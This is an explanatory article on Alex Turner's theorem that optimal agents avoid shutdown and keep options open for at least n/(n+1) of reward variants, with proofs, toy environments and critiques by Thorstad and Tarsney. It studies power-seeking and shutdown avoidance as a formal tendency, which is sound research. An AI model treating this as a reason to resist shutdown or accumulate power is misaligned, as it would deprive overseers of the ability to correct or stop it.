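# Turner's result that instrumental convergence strengthens as more power is at stake

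## What the result says and the ideas it needs

In July 2021 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher then at Oregon State University, announced a result about how often keeping options open is optimal for an agent. Suppose one choice leaves an agent with n times as many options as another. For any goal, written as one number for each outcome, reassigning those numbers among the outcomes in every possible way produces a set of goals. The choice that leaves more options is optimal for at least n/(n+1) of the goals in that set. This minimum share is two-thirds with twice as many options and three-quarters with three times as many, and it approaches one as n grows.

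The result quantifies an older, informal idea. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with many different final goals will find the same means useful, such as staying active or gaining resources. Bostrom's version is called the instrumental convergence thesis. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) had already proved a version of the thesis for agents that always choose perfectly, but its theorem did not show whether the tendency was slight or overwhelming.

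### Candy now, or chocolate or a hug later

In Turner's example, an agent begins at Start and can either take candy, which ends the episode, or wait. If it waits, it picks either chocolate or a hug at the next step, and either choice ends the episode. For how many goals is waiting the better first move?

Turner makes the question exact with a Markov decision process (MDP), which models an environment as a set of states and the actions that move an agent between them. This one has five states: Start, Wait, candy, chocolate and hug. The last three are terminal states, which the agent can never leave. "Ending the episode" is therefore slightly misleading, because time continues and the agent stays in the candy state forever. Researchers often represent a machine's shutdown as a terminal state too, so this example can also represent a problem about survival.

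A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, which the agent receives as reward at every time step it spends there. In these theorems, the reward function represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy earns the highest possible reward under that function.

"Highest possible" depends on how the agent weighs early reward against late reward. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the reward for candy with the reward for Wait and ignores chocolate and the hug. Waiting has no advantage for that agent. Swapping those two rewards reverses which move is better, so each move is better under equally many assignments of rewards.

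Turner's bound concerns agents at the far-sighted extreme, which maximise average reward per time step over the long run. A policy that does this is called average-optimal. Suppose Wait has a reward of −1,000, chocolate 10 and candy 5. Over a million steps, an agent that waits for chocolate averages about 9.999 per step, while an agent that takes candy averages 5. As the run gets longer, the effect of the one step in Wait on the average shrinks to zero, so only the agent's final state matters. In the candy environment, an average-optimal policy therefore goes to whichever terminal state has the highest reward.

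In the simplest case, an option is a terminal state the agent can reach. Taking candy leaves one option and waiting leaves two, so n is 2.

### Six variants of one reward function

There are infinitely many reward functions, so the share of them that favours waiting depends on how we weight them. Turner avoids having to choose a weighting by comparing each reward function only with the others in its orbit, which is the set of all variants that result from reassigning its values among the states.

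Give the three outcomes the rewards 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to hand them out.

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Take candy |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Take candy |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Wait |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Wait |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Wait |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Wait |

Waiting is optimal in four of the six rows and candy in the other two. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which proves the general bound, gives the same six rows for the video game Pac-Man. Death by ghost replaces candy, and a cherry and an apple replace chocolate and the hug.

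Any three different values give the same count, with the largest landing on candy in two of the six arrangements. The table leaves out the rewards for Start and Wait, which the full orbit also shuffles. Five different values have 120 arrangements. Whichever three values end up on the terminal states, the largest of the three is on candy a third of the time, so the full count is 80 for waiting and 40 for candy, which is the same ratio.

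If two of the three outcomes tie, with rewards of 10, 10 and 0, there are only three distinct arrangements. Waiting is strictly better when chocolate and the hug have the two 10s. In the other two arrangements, candy ties with one of the outcomes available after waiting, so either first move is optimal. Waiting is therefore optimal in all three variants but strictly better in only one, and candy is never strictly better. The exact n-to-1 bound allows for ties by comparing only the variants where one set of options is strictly better. In every orbit, the larger set is strictly better in at least n times as many variants as the smaller set is. The "at least two-thirds" figure for waiting also includes tied variants, because waiting is optimal in them.

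The bound holds in every orbit, not just on average over all reward functions. A bound on the average alone would allow some family of goals in which candy is usually better, and a designer might hope to stay inside that family. The orbit bound rules out any such family that is closed under rearrangement, because whatever values the designer starts from, at most a third of the ways of placing them make candy strictly better.

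The argument also covers the more familiar probabilistic case. If the states' rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, all arrangements of those rewards are equally likely, so waiting is optimal with probability exactly two-thirds. Turner's first theorems about power-seeking assumed rewards of this kind, and he says he looked on and off for half a year for a way to drop the assumption before he found orbits.

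### From "at least half" to n to one

The 2021 theorem compares two sets of options where the larger contains a copy of the smaller. A copy is roughly what the smaller set becomes when pairs of states are swapped. For example, swapping candy with chocolate turns the set containing only candy into the set containing only chocolate, which is part of what waiting offers. Given such a swap and some conditions on the rest of the environment, Turner and colleagues proved that in every orbit, at least as many variants strictly favour the larger set as strictly favour the smaller. With ties included, the larger set is optimal for at least half of each orbit.

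After chocolate is matched with candy, the hug is left over on the waiting side. When the larger set has a spare option like this that is uniquely best for some reward function, the guarantee doesn't hold in reverse for the smaller set, and in at least one orbit strictly more reward functions favor the larger set. The theorem doesn't specify how many more. For the rewards 10, 5 and 0, the count is four to two, but three to three would also have satisfied the theorem.

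This guarantee looks weak when one choice leaves far more options open than another. Turner and colleagues apply their theory to a position in Pac-Man where moving left means immediate death, a single terminal state, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run possibilities open. The guarantee for staying alive still covers only half of each orbit. They suspected that the real share was higher, and in their discussion of future work they asked whether an environment where the theorem holds for one million different swaps guarantees a more pronounced incentive than one where it holds for a single swap.

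On 22 June 2021, Turner posted *Environmental Structure Can Cause Instrumental Convergence* under a username (TurnTrout, 2021) on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment. In it, Turner explained the "at least half" theorem and asked whether the guarantee could sometimes be raised to three-quarters. Turner also gave a semi-formal argument for two-thirds in the candy environment: each variant that makes candy strictly best yields two that make waiting strictly best, one by swapping candy's reward with chocolate's and one by swapping it with the hug's. Turner conjectured that the share would approach one as waiting opened up more choices, but did not yet understand the general case.

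About a week later he had an answer, which he announced in a second post on 11 July 2021 as a "scaling law for instrumental convergence". The post stated the law informally and repeated the candy argument as an intuition, but the proofs were still in a private draft. The "at least half" paper appeared at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. Readers could check the new bound in 2022, when Turner and Prasad Tadepalli released a preprint in June and then published the paper at that year's NeurIPS, with the proof for optimal policies in an appendix.

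Turner and Tadepalli answer yes to the question about multiple swaps, provided the swaps do not interfere with one another. They return to a toy environment from the 2021 paper in which the agent can end up in one dead end or settle in any of three other states. Under the old theorem, avoiding the dead end was average-optimal for at least half of every orbit. The new theorem raises that lower bound to three-quarters, as expected with three options against one.

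On 16 May 2023 Turner added a disclaimer to the July 2021 post. He wrote that its narrow technical claims are correct but that the post is "practically irrelevant to alignment".

### What "power at stake" and "most" mean

The title of the July post says that instrumental convergence gets stronger the more power is at stake. "Power at stake" here means a ratio: the options the agent keeps if it makes one choice, divided by the options it keeps if it makes the other. Turner's own gloss is control if you survive over control if you die. Two options against one and four against two therefore give the same bound, since both ratios are 2. (Turner also has a formal measure called POWER, an average of how well an agent could do from a given state across many reward functions, but the n-to-1 count does not use it.)

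What grows in proportion to the ratio is the guaranteed odds. The guaranteed share rises quickly at first and then has little room left:

| Options kept by the larger choice, per option kept by the smaller | Guaranteed odds | Guaranteed share of each orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 10 to 1 | 10/11 |
| 100 | 100 to 1 | 100/101 |

Turner's most extreme illustration is an environment where living leaves 10⁵³ possible outcomes and dying leaves one. For any reward function, staying alive is then average-optimal for all but at most one in 10⁵³ + 1 of its variants. He expected something similar in the real world, where an agent that survives can do trillions of things and one that does not can do very little.

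"Most" refers to a count in which every variant has the same weight, so a figure like that is not the probability that an advanced AI system would resist being switched off. Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote to the 2021 paper that people may be more likely to specify some variants than others. They add later that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

A designer who wants the agent to accept the candy might assign a reward of 10 to candy, 5 to chocolate and 0 to the hug. An optimal agent with that reward function takes the candy. The four rows of the table in which waiting wins describe other reward functions, so they do not make this agent any more likely to wait. They would matter to the designer if mistakes in writing down rewards tended to scatter the numbers at random over the outcomes, but the theorem does not cover how people make mistakes. Turner agreed when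 a reader raised this under the July post, replying that he was not trying to say which variants people would be likely to specify.

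## How the bound is proved

The proof counts variants of a reward function. Applying n different swaps to each variant that favours the smaller set of options gives n variants that favour the larger set. The theorem's conditions guarantee that the swaps have this effect and that all the resulting variants are different, so at least n times as many variants favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

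### The exact statement

So far an option has been a terminal state. Many environments let an agent keep moving forever, so the theorem defines an option more broadly, as a list of the fraction of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Ending up with chocolate is the list with 1 for chocolate and 0 for everything else, and alternating between two rooms is the list with one half for each room. An option's average reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its fraction, so alternating between rooms with rewards of 6 and 2 earns an average of 4 per step.

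An option is undominated if it is uniquely best for at least one reward function. If the agent can stay in either room for as long as it likes, alternating between them is dominated, since the average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one. If the agent cannot stay in one of the rooms, alternating may be the only way to collect a high reward there, so it can be uniquely best.

Theorem D.11, in the appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, compares two sets of options available from the same state, a smaller set D′ and a larger set D. It has two assumptions:

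1. D contains n copies of D′.
2. The undominated options outside both sets share no states with the options in D′ or D.

Therefore, in every orbit, at least n times as many variants strictly favour D as strictly favour D′. A variant strictly favours D when some option in D is average-optimal and no option in D′ is.

D contains n copies of D′ if there are n rearrangements of the states, φ₁ to φₙ, that meet three conditions. Each φᵢ only swaps separate pairs of states, so applying it twice restores the original order. Each φᵢ turns D′ into a set Dᵢ that lies inside D, and it maps every other copy Dⱼ to itself. D may also include options that belong to no copy.

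In the candy environment, D′ contains only candy, and D contains chocolate and the hug. Swapping candy with chocolate gives one copy of D′ in D, and swapping candy with the hug gives another. Neither swap moves the copy made by the other. Using the candy–chocolate swap again does not give a third copy, because it would move the chocolate, which is already the first copy.

The same requirement excludes partly overlapping copies. Suppose D′ has terminal states a and b, and D has c, d and e. The sets {c, d} and {d, e} are both the right size, but they don't count as two copies because the rearrangement that swaps a with c and b with d turns {d, e} into {b, e}. D therefore contains one copy of D′, with one state left over.

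The need for the second assumption is less obvious. Consider a robot that starts on the floor of a room. It can switch itself off forever or go to a charging dock, and from the dock it can either stay or return to the floor. It has three long-run options: off, docked, or alternating between dock and floor. Let D′ contain only "off" and D only "docked". One swap turns either set into the other, so with n = 1 the theorem would say that at least as many variants favour docking as favour switching off. Here are the six variants for rewards of 4, 3 and 0:

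| Off | Dock | Floor | Average from alternating | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | Off |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | Off |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Off |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Docked |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | Docked |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | Alternating |

Switching off wins three variants and docking wins two. The alternating option belongs to neither set but uses the dock, so it competes with docking in a way it doesn't with switching off. The second assumption excludes cases like this one.

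### The count for candy

In the candy environment, one swap exchanges the rewards for candy and chocolate, and the other exchanges the rewards for candy and the hug. Each swap turns a variant that favours candy into one that favours waiting.

With rewards listed in the order candy, chocolate, hug, the two candy-favouring variants of 10, 5 and 0 go to these four:

| Variant favouring candy | After swapping candy and chocolate | After swapping candy and the hug |
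|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

All four results differ, whatever the rewards. If two results in the same column were equal, undoing the swap would turn both into the same variant, but they came from different ones. Results in different columns differ because chocolate is the unique best outcome in one column and the hug is the unique best in the other. So at least twice as many variants favour waiting as favour candy.

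### The count in general

Let D′ and D be any sets that satisfy the two assumptions. Let R be a variant that strictly favours D′, and let M be the highest average reward available under R. Some option in D′ earns M, and every option in D earns less.

Apply φᵢ to the rewards, so that each pair of swapped states exchanges its numbers. (Turner and Tadepalli first trim φᵢ so that it moves only states that options in D′ or D use.) Whatever an option earned before, its counterpart under φᵢ earns afterwards. In the new variant:

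- The best option in the copy Dᵢ earns M, because Dᵢ has exchanged earnings with D′.
- Every option in D′ earns less than M, for the same reason.
- Every option in the other copies still earns less than M, because φᵢ turns each of those copies into itself.
- Undominated options outside both sets earn what they did before, which is at most M, because φᵢ moves none of their states.
- Leftover options in D could earn any amount. If one of them beats M, the best option is still in D.

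Dominated options outside both sets never beat every undominated option, so they don't affect the comparison. D therefore contains an average-optimal option and D′ does not, so the new variant strictly favours D.

The new variants are all different. A single φᵢ never turns two different variants into the same one, since applying it again recovers the original. Two different swaps, φᵢ and φⱼ, can't produce the same variant either. If they did, the list above, applied to φᵢ, would imply that the best option in Dᵢ earns more in that variant than the best option in Dⱼ, while the same list applied to φⱼ would imply the reverse. So if N variants strictly favour D′, the swaps produce nN different variants that strictly favour D.

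Turner and Tadepalli prove the theorem more generally, for rearrangements of a probability distribution over reward functions. A distribution favours D if D is more likely than D′ to contain an average-optimal option. A single reward function is the special case in which one function has probability 1. The argument has the same structure but uses probabilities of being optimal instead of average rewards.

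### What goes wrong when results coincide

Having two swaps that each reverse a decision is not enough for a 2-to-1 bound. Turner and Tadepalli show this with an invented decision rule for Pac-Man, where the outcomes are death by ghost and two kinds of fruit. The rule takes as input an arrangement of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 over the three outcomes. It favours death for three of the six arrangements and fruit for the other three. Here are the death-favouring arrangements, in the order ghost, first fruit, second fruit:

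| Arrangement favouring death | After swapping ghost and first fruit | After swapping ghost and second fruit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

Every swap reverses the decision, as in the candy example. But the six results are only three different arrangements, each appearing twice. The final count is three to three, so the 1-to-1 bound holds and the 2-to-1 bound fails.

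An average-optimal agent can't behave like this. When candy and chocolate exchange rewards, the hug's reward and its value to the agent stay the same. Under the invented rule, going from 1, 3, 2 to 3, 1, 2 leaves the second fruit with the number 2, yet its score jumps from 0 to 2. The general version of the counting lemma has a separate condition that forbids such jumps.

### From odds to a share of the orbit

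Let x be the number of variants that strictly favour D, y the number that strictly favour D′, and t the number that favour neither. The theorem gives x ≥ ny. Adding y to both sides gives x + y ≥ (n + 1)y, so y is at most 1/(n + 1) of x + y. Including the t variants in the total cannot increase that fraction. So D does at least as well as D′ in at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit.

Proving that D does strictly better, rather than at least as well, requires a further assumption. For example, a reward function that gives every state the same number has only one variant. Every option ties under it, so D does at least as well in 100% of that orbit and strictly better in 0%.

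The t variants also include those in which some option outside both sets beats everything in D and D′. Suppose the agent at Start could also choose a fourth terminal state, toffee. Four different rewards can be assigned to the terminal states in 24 ways. Waiting is best in 12, candy in 6 and toffee in 6. Waiting is still optimal twice as often as candy, but in only half the arrangements. The claim that D is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of variants therefore follows from the theorem only when D and D′ together include every undominated option, as in the original candy problem.

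Turner's July 2021 post also conjectured a strict version, in which the larger set is strictly optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of variants for almost all reward functions. When the two sets don't overlap and together cover every option, the strict version follows from the theorem because ties almost never occur. Two different options earn the same average only if the rewards satisfy an exact equation, and a finite environment has finitely many such equations. If the rewards are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 no variant has a tie.

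| Copies (n) | Guaranteed odds | Guaranteed share | Gain in share from one more copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1/2 (50%) | 16.7 percentage points |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 2/3 (66.7%) | 8.3 points |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 3/4 (75%) | 5 points |
| 25 | 25 to 1 | 25/26 (96.2%) | 0.14 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000/1,001 (99.9%) | 0.0001 points |

Going from 25 copies to 1,000 multiplies the guaranteed odds by 40 but adds less than four percentage points to the share.

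The odds and shares in the table are lower limits. The theorem shows that the guaranteed minimum share of settings that produce power-seeking rises with the power at stake. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the share itself as rising, but the true share could be 90% in an environment with two copies and exactly 75% in another with three.

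### Avoiding shutdown in a toy environment

Corollary D.12 applies the theorem to states in which the agent can stay forever. Let D′ consist of staying in any of k such states, and suppose that the agent could instead stay in any of n × k others. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many variants strictly favour ending up somewhere outside D′ as strictly favour D′. The proof divides the other states into n blocks of k and swaps D′ with one block at a time. D contains every option not in D′, so no options remain outside the two sets and the second assumption holds automatically.

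The toy environment from the 2021 paper has eight states. From the start, the agent can go up to a terminal state that represents shutdown, or it can go left or right. Each side has an entry state, which the agent only passes through, and two states beyond it. On the left, the agent can stay in only one of those two, though it can also alternate between them. On the right, it can stay in either. The agent can therefore stay in three states other than shutdown. With k = 1 and n = 3, the corollary gives the three-quarters bound for avoiding shutdown.

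The alternating option on the left is undominated, and it shares a state with one of the three copies. The theorem would not apply if D contained only the three "stay here" options, for the same reason as in the robot example, so the corollary also includes the alternating option in D as a leftover. That option can also raise the true share above three-quarters. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 5. On the left, the state where the agent can stay has a reward of 4, and the state it alternates with has a reward of 10. On the right, both states where the agent can stay have rewards below 5. Shutdown beats staying in any of those three states, but alternating on the left earns an average of 7 per step and beats shutdown.

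Turner and Tadepalli add that perhaps "only one in a million" reward functions makes immediate death average-optimal for Pac-Man. They give no count of the game's options, so the figure only illustrates how far the bound could go. Guaranteeing it through the corollary would require finding 999,999 other states in which the agent could stay.

### Fractions of a copy

The theorem counts only whole copies of the smaller set, so it can leave out some options in the larger one. In an example from the July 2021 post, dying leaves 2 terminal states and living leaves 51. The 51 states contain 25 separate pairs with one state left over, so n is 25 and the guaranteed share for living is 25/26. Turner conjectured that the leftover state should count too, which would raise the share to 51/53, an increase of only about 0.07 percentage points. The difference is larger when the sets are closer in size.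 With two options against three, the theorem guarantees only one-half, while the conjecture would give three-fifths.

When all the options are separate terminal states with distinct rewards, symmetry is enough to prove the larger figure. Across all the ways of assigning any 53 distinct rewards to the 53 terminal states, each state gets the highest reward equally often. One of the 51 living states therefore gets it in exactly 51/53 of the assignments.

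Counting swaps gives the same answer and shows how the original proof would have to change. Starting from a variant in which a dying state is best, swapping that state's reward with the reward of each living state in turn gives 51 variants that favour living. Different starting variants can now produce the same result, but each living-favouring variant arises exactly twice, once from each dying state, so the odds are 51 to 2 in favour of living.

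The bound also holds when terminal states tie for the top reward. If two states share it, there are 1,378 ways to place those two rewards. Both are on the dying side in 1 of them and both on the living side in 1,275, so the odds that living rather than dying is strictly better are 1,275 to 1, far higher than 51 to 2. If three or more states share the top reward, dying is never strictly better.

The formal version, conjecture D.13, is harder to prove because it covers probability distributions over reward functions as well as single ones. Suppose dying leaves two terminal states and living leaves three. Each dying state has a 30% chance of being the best outcome, and the first living state has a 40% chance. Dying is then more likely to be optimal, by 60% to 40%. Swapping the first dying state with the first living state should reverse this, but it raises the probability that dying is optimal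 to 70%. The original proof moves the whole of D′ at once, so its full probability moves too, but this isn't guaranteed when the pieces move one at a time. Turner and Tadepalli suspect a proof would have to extend their general counting lemma to fractional copies.

The printed conjecture also needs a correction. It places no condition on options outside the two sets, so it would apply to the robot choosing between "off" and "docked". In that case it implies odds of at least 1 to 1 for docking, but the actual count is two to three. Any true version needs something like the theorem's second assumption.

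As of December 2026, there seems to be no published proof of a corrected version. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), a philosophical examination of these theorems, cites three papers with related theorems, the latest from 2023. That year, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* restated the general n-to-1 theorem and used it to reason about trained agents.

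## Which environments the bound covers and how options are counted

The proof assumes that the agent maximises average reward and can always see which state it is in, that the environment has finitely many states, and that exact swaps turn one set of options into part of the other. Small changes to the candy environment show what each assumption contributes.

### Average reward

An agent with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, so waiting loses its advantage. If the states' rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, waiting is then optimal with probability one-half instead of two-thirds. Turner and colleagues make the same point about the first move in their eight-state environment.

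For uniform draws between 0 and 1, waiting is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6. That probability is 58.3% at γ = 0.5 and 65% at γ = 0.9, and it approaches 66.7% as γ approaches 1.

The guarantee for every orbit is more fragile because it fails at any discount rate below 1. One counterexample gives one of the five states a reward of −1 and the others 0. Candy is strictly better when Wait has the −1, waiting is strictly better when candy has it, and the two moves tie in the other three variants, so the count is one to one. An agent that maximises average reward would ignore the single step in Wait, so candy would never be strictly better.

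When all five rewards differ, the 80-to-40 count holds again once γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the rewards. With rewards of −1,000 for Wait, 10 for chocolate and 5 for candy, the agent waits only if γ is above about 0.995.

### Finitely many states, all visible

With infinitely many terminal states, infinitely many variants can favour each side, so "twice as many" loses its ordinary meaning. There may also be no optimal policy. For example, if successive terminal states have rewards of 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, each is followed by a better one. Turner defends the finite case by arguing that a finite mind can consider only finitely many outcomes.

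Full observability matters because an agent can use an option only if it can tell how to reach it. Suppose chocolate and the hug are behind two identical doors, in random order. Waiting then gives an equal chance of each, whichever door the agent opens. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, candy is better whenever it is worth 10 or 9, because the doors then average at most 5. Candy therefore wins four of the six variants, the reverse of the original count.

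Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that the real world is not fully observable. Turner had already addressed part of this problem in an August 2021 follow-up post. He argued that the theorems apply beyond MDPs, to any agent that chooses from a finite set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), gives each outcome a number and maximises the expected value. An outcome can be the whole history of what the agent observes, so the agent does not need to see the underlying state.

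This removes the formal requirement, but the bound still doesn't cover the two-door example. Waiting there offers only one option, a half-and-half lottery, and relabelling outcomes can't turn certain candy into that lottery, so waiting includes no copy of the candy option. This problem doesn't arise when actions fully determine observations, because any history can then be swapped with any other.

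In Turner's example, an agent sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and its later actions change nothing it sees. With four pixels and four moves, an agent that instead starts by flipping the second pixel has three moves left and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to make them. These lead to only 8 different final images, because three flips always change an odd number of pixels.

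| What the goal depends on | Options after dying | Options after surviving | Guaranteed odds for surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final image | 1 | 8 | 8 to 1 |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 64 | 64 to 1 |
| The images and the agent's own actions | 64 | 64 | 1 to 1 |

In the last row, a dead agent can still choose among 64 sequences of useless actions, and the goal may rank one of them highest. Turner found the same ordering in general, with very strong convergence for goals about observation histories, weaker convergence for rewards attached to states, and none for goals about histories that include actions. The environment is the same in all three rows, so the bound also depends on which outcomes a goal can rank differently.

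### Exact symmetry

Randomness in the environment easily breaks the symmetry that the theorem needs. A commenter under Turner's June 2021 post described a Pac-Man game in which a ghost moves at random. Running into the ghost immediately leads to one particular game-over state for certain. If Pac-Man escapes, no policy can guarantee any particular game-over state, because the state includes the ghost's position. The commenter concluded that the options after escaping contain no copy of immediate death. Turner and colleagues also mention irregular randomness as an obstacle, and leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

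Turner replies in his July 2021 post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets For Optimal Policies*, that environments that almost have the right symmetries should almost obey the theorems. He calls his reasoning a "quick, non-legible sketch". If rewards are drawn uniformly, a small change in the available options should only slightly change the probability that each is optimal. He expects most orbits to keep favouring the larger set.

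In the candy environment, for example, suppose that after waiting, the agent gets the outcome it chooses 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. The theorem then gives no bound, because no swap turns getting candy for certain into a 99-to-1 mixture. But for uniformly distributed rewards, waiting is still optimal with probability 66.3%, compared with 66.7% when the agent always gets its choice.

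In some orbits, however, the majority reverses. Suppose the rewards are 10, 9.95 and 0. If the outcomes available after waiting are worth 10 and 0, an agent that waits and aims for the 10 expects at most 9.9. Candy is therefore better when it is worth 9.95 as well as when it is worth 10, which makes it better in four of the six variants. Near-symmetry can preserve the average over goals without preserving the guarantee for each orbit, which was the main advantage of the orbit result.

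### POWER and counts of options

For a state s and discount rate γ, Turner and colleagues define their formal measure of power as:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward available from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes a reward the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1, the case without discounting.

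From candy, the agent can only stay, so the expression inside the brackets is γ/(1 − γ) times candy's reward. The factor outside the brackets cancels γ/(1 − γ), leaving just the reward. For uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2. From Wait, the same calculation leaves the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3. The agent therefore has more POWER at Wait than at candy.

Waiting is also optimal with probability 2/3, but this matches the POWER of Wait only by a coincidence of the uniform distribution. If we square every reward, the POWER of Wait falls to 1/2 and that of candy to 1/3. Squaring doesn't change which reward is largest, so waiting is still optimal with probability 2/3. The count for an average-optimal agent choosing among terminal states depends only on how the rewards rank, whereas POWER depends on their sizes.

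An action that leads to a state with more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

A lobby and a corridor are enough to reproduce these figures. From the start, an agent can enter either one. It can stay in the lobby forever or move on to the corridor, which leads to two terminal rooms. The lobby therefore gives access to three places to stay and the corridor to two. For uniform rewards, the averages of the best of three and the best of two are 3/4 and 2/3. But entering the lobby is worthwhile only if the lobby itself is the best place, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise it is a detour that costs one step. (These probabilities are for an agent with γ approaching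 1, which still minds a wasted step. Under average reward alone, the detour costs nothing.)

The commenter who raised the random ghost gave a longer version, with the states in a row. At each state the agent can stay or move to the next, and the last state represents shutdown. With five states, staying in the first keeps the most POWER, but for four out of five goals the best state to end up in is a later one. Most goals therefore favour moving towards the shutdown state, although most also favour stopping before it.

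Turner agreed that in the commenter's example, the action with more POWER is not the one that tends to be optimal. He pointed out that the two actions do not lead to separate sets of options, because an agent that stays can still move on later. When each action at a fork leads to a separate set of options, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set tends both to have more POWER and to be average-optimal. The n-to-1 bound compares sets of options, so it supports a claim about power only where the environment has such a fork.

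### Dividing one state into several

In a short discussion of "invariances" in the July 2021 post, Turner suggested that the results are in certain ways unaffected by more precise sensors. If dying gives one option and living gives n, splitting every outcome in two gives 2 and 2n, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

A commenter objected that a more detailed description might divide only one branch. Suppose the candy state becomes two states, red candy and green candy, while chocolate and the hug stay as they are. Each branch then has two options, so the guarantee for waiting falls from two-thirds to one-half. With four colours of candy, the bound is 2 to 1 in favour of taking candy.

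The colours change the count because the orbit now includes goals that value red and green candy differently. If we allowed only rearrangements that give all candy the same reward, the count would be 2-to-1 again. The commenter added that an agent might model one part of the world in more detail than another, so that most of the options counted would come from the more detailed part. Turner agreed and said this was why he had called his remarks only the start of a theory.

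### The Dreamland problem

David Thorstad bases an objection on this dependence in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that each represent something harmless, such as counting sheep. An agent can enter Dreamland but never leave, and once inside it can move from any state to any other. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the 2021 theorem then favours entering it.

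A simplified calculation with terminal states shows how far the n-to-1 bound can swing:

| Options outside shutdown | Shutdown or Dreamland options | Side the bound favours | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Avoiding shutdown | 4/5 (80%) |
| 4 | 40 | Entering Dreamland | 10/11 (90.9%) |

Thorstad presents Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger could easily be remedied by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise all the sheep-counting states as much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he argues that it gives up the counting argument. If 40 harmless states may count as one, we can't infer much about what an agent will do from the number of states on either side.

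Turner's best available answer is that the agent's own model of the world determines which states count. He made this argument in a separate discussion, about a critic who might posit "5 googolplex" versions of Pac-Man's game-over screen. Once we fix how an agent represents states and actions, and how the environment behaves, the number of options it has is also fixed, so a critic can't add states that the agent doesn't represent. A reader replied that this moves the arbitrariness to the choice of representation. Turner answered that which agents people will build is an empirical question.

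This answers the charge that the count is arbitrary, but it means we can no longer get n just by observing that a living agent can do more than a dead one. We also need to know which differences the agent represents and which of those its reward function can treat separately. If a designer built an agent with 40 separately rewarded dream states, the theorem would favour Dreamland, which is Thorstad's first alternative.

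### Ranking power without counting states

The philosopher Christian Tarsney took a different approach in 2025. His agent moves through a decision tree, where each position offers a set of lotteries over final outcomes, and it maximises expected utility. Its utility function is random. Tarsney assumes that relabelling outcomes leaves the distribution of utility functions unchanged, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent is almost never indifferent between all outcomes. He then defines four ways in which one position can give more power than another:

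| Relation | The stronger position's lotteries | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Include all the weaker position's lotteries and at least one more | More likely to take the stronger position |
| Interiority | Surround the weaker position's lotteries, extending beyond them in every direction | Takes the stronger position with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Satisfy inclusion after a relabelling of outcomes | At least as likely to take the stronger position |
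| Permuted interiority | Satisfy interiority after a relabelling of outcomes | More likely to take the stronger position |

We can support survival as a common goal without counting states if the options it offers include all those that death offers. Tarsney supposes that a surviving agent could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. Survival then offers everything that death offers, plus whatever the agent can achieve by acting. The argument still depends on how outcomes are described, because it treats a dead agent and an idle one as producing the same outcomes, but dividing those shared outcomes more finely makes no difference. The argument doesn't apply to Dreamland, because an agent that stays outside can't produce Dreamland's states.

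Permuted inclusion is the closest to Turner's idea of a copy, but Tarsney uses an example to show why its guarantee is weak. Going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping A and B turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, so going down offers a copy of the upper lottery and one extra lottery. But the extra lottery helps only agents that prefer B to A, and they would go down without it. Agents that prefer A to B go up, so both moves are equally likely.

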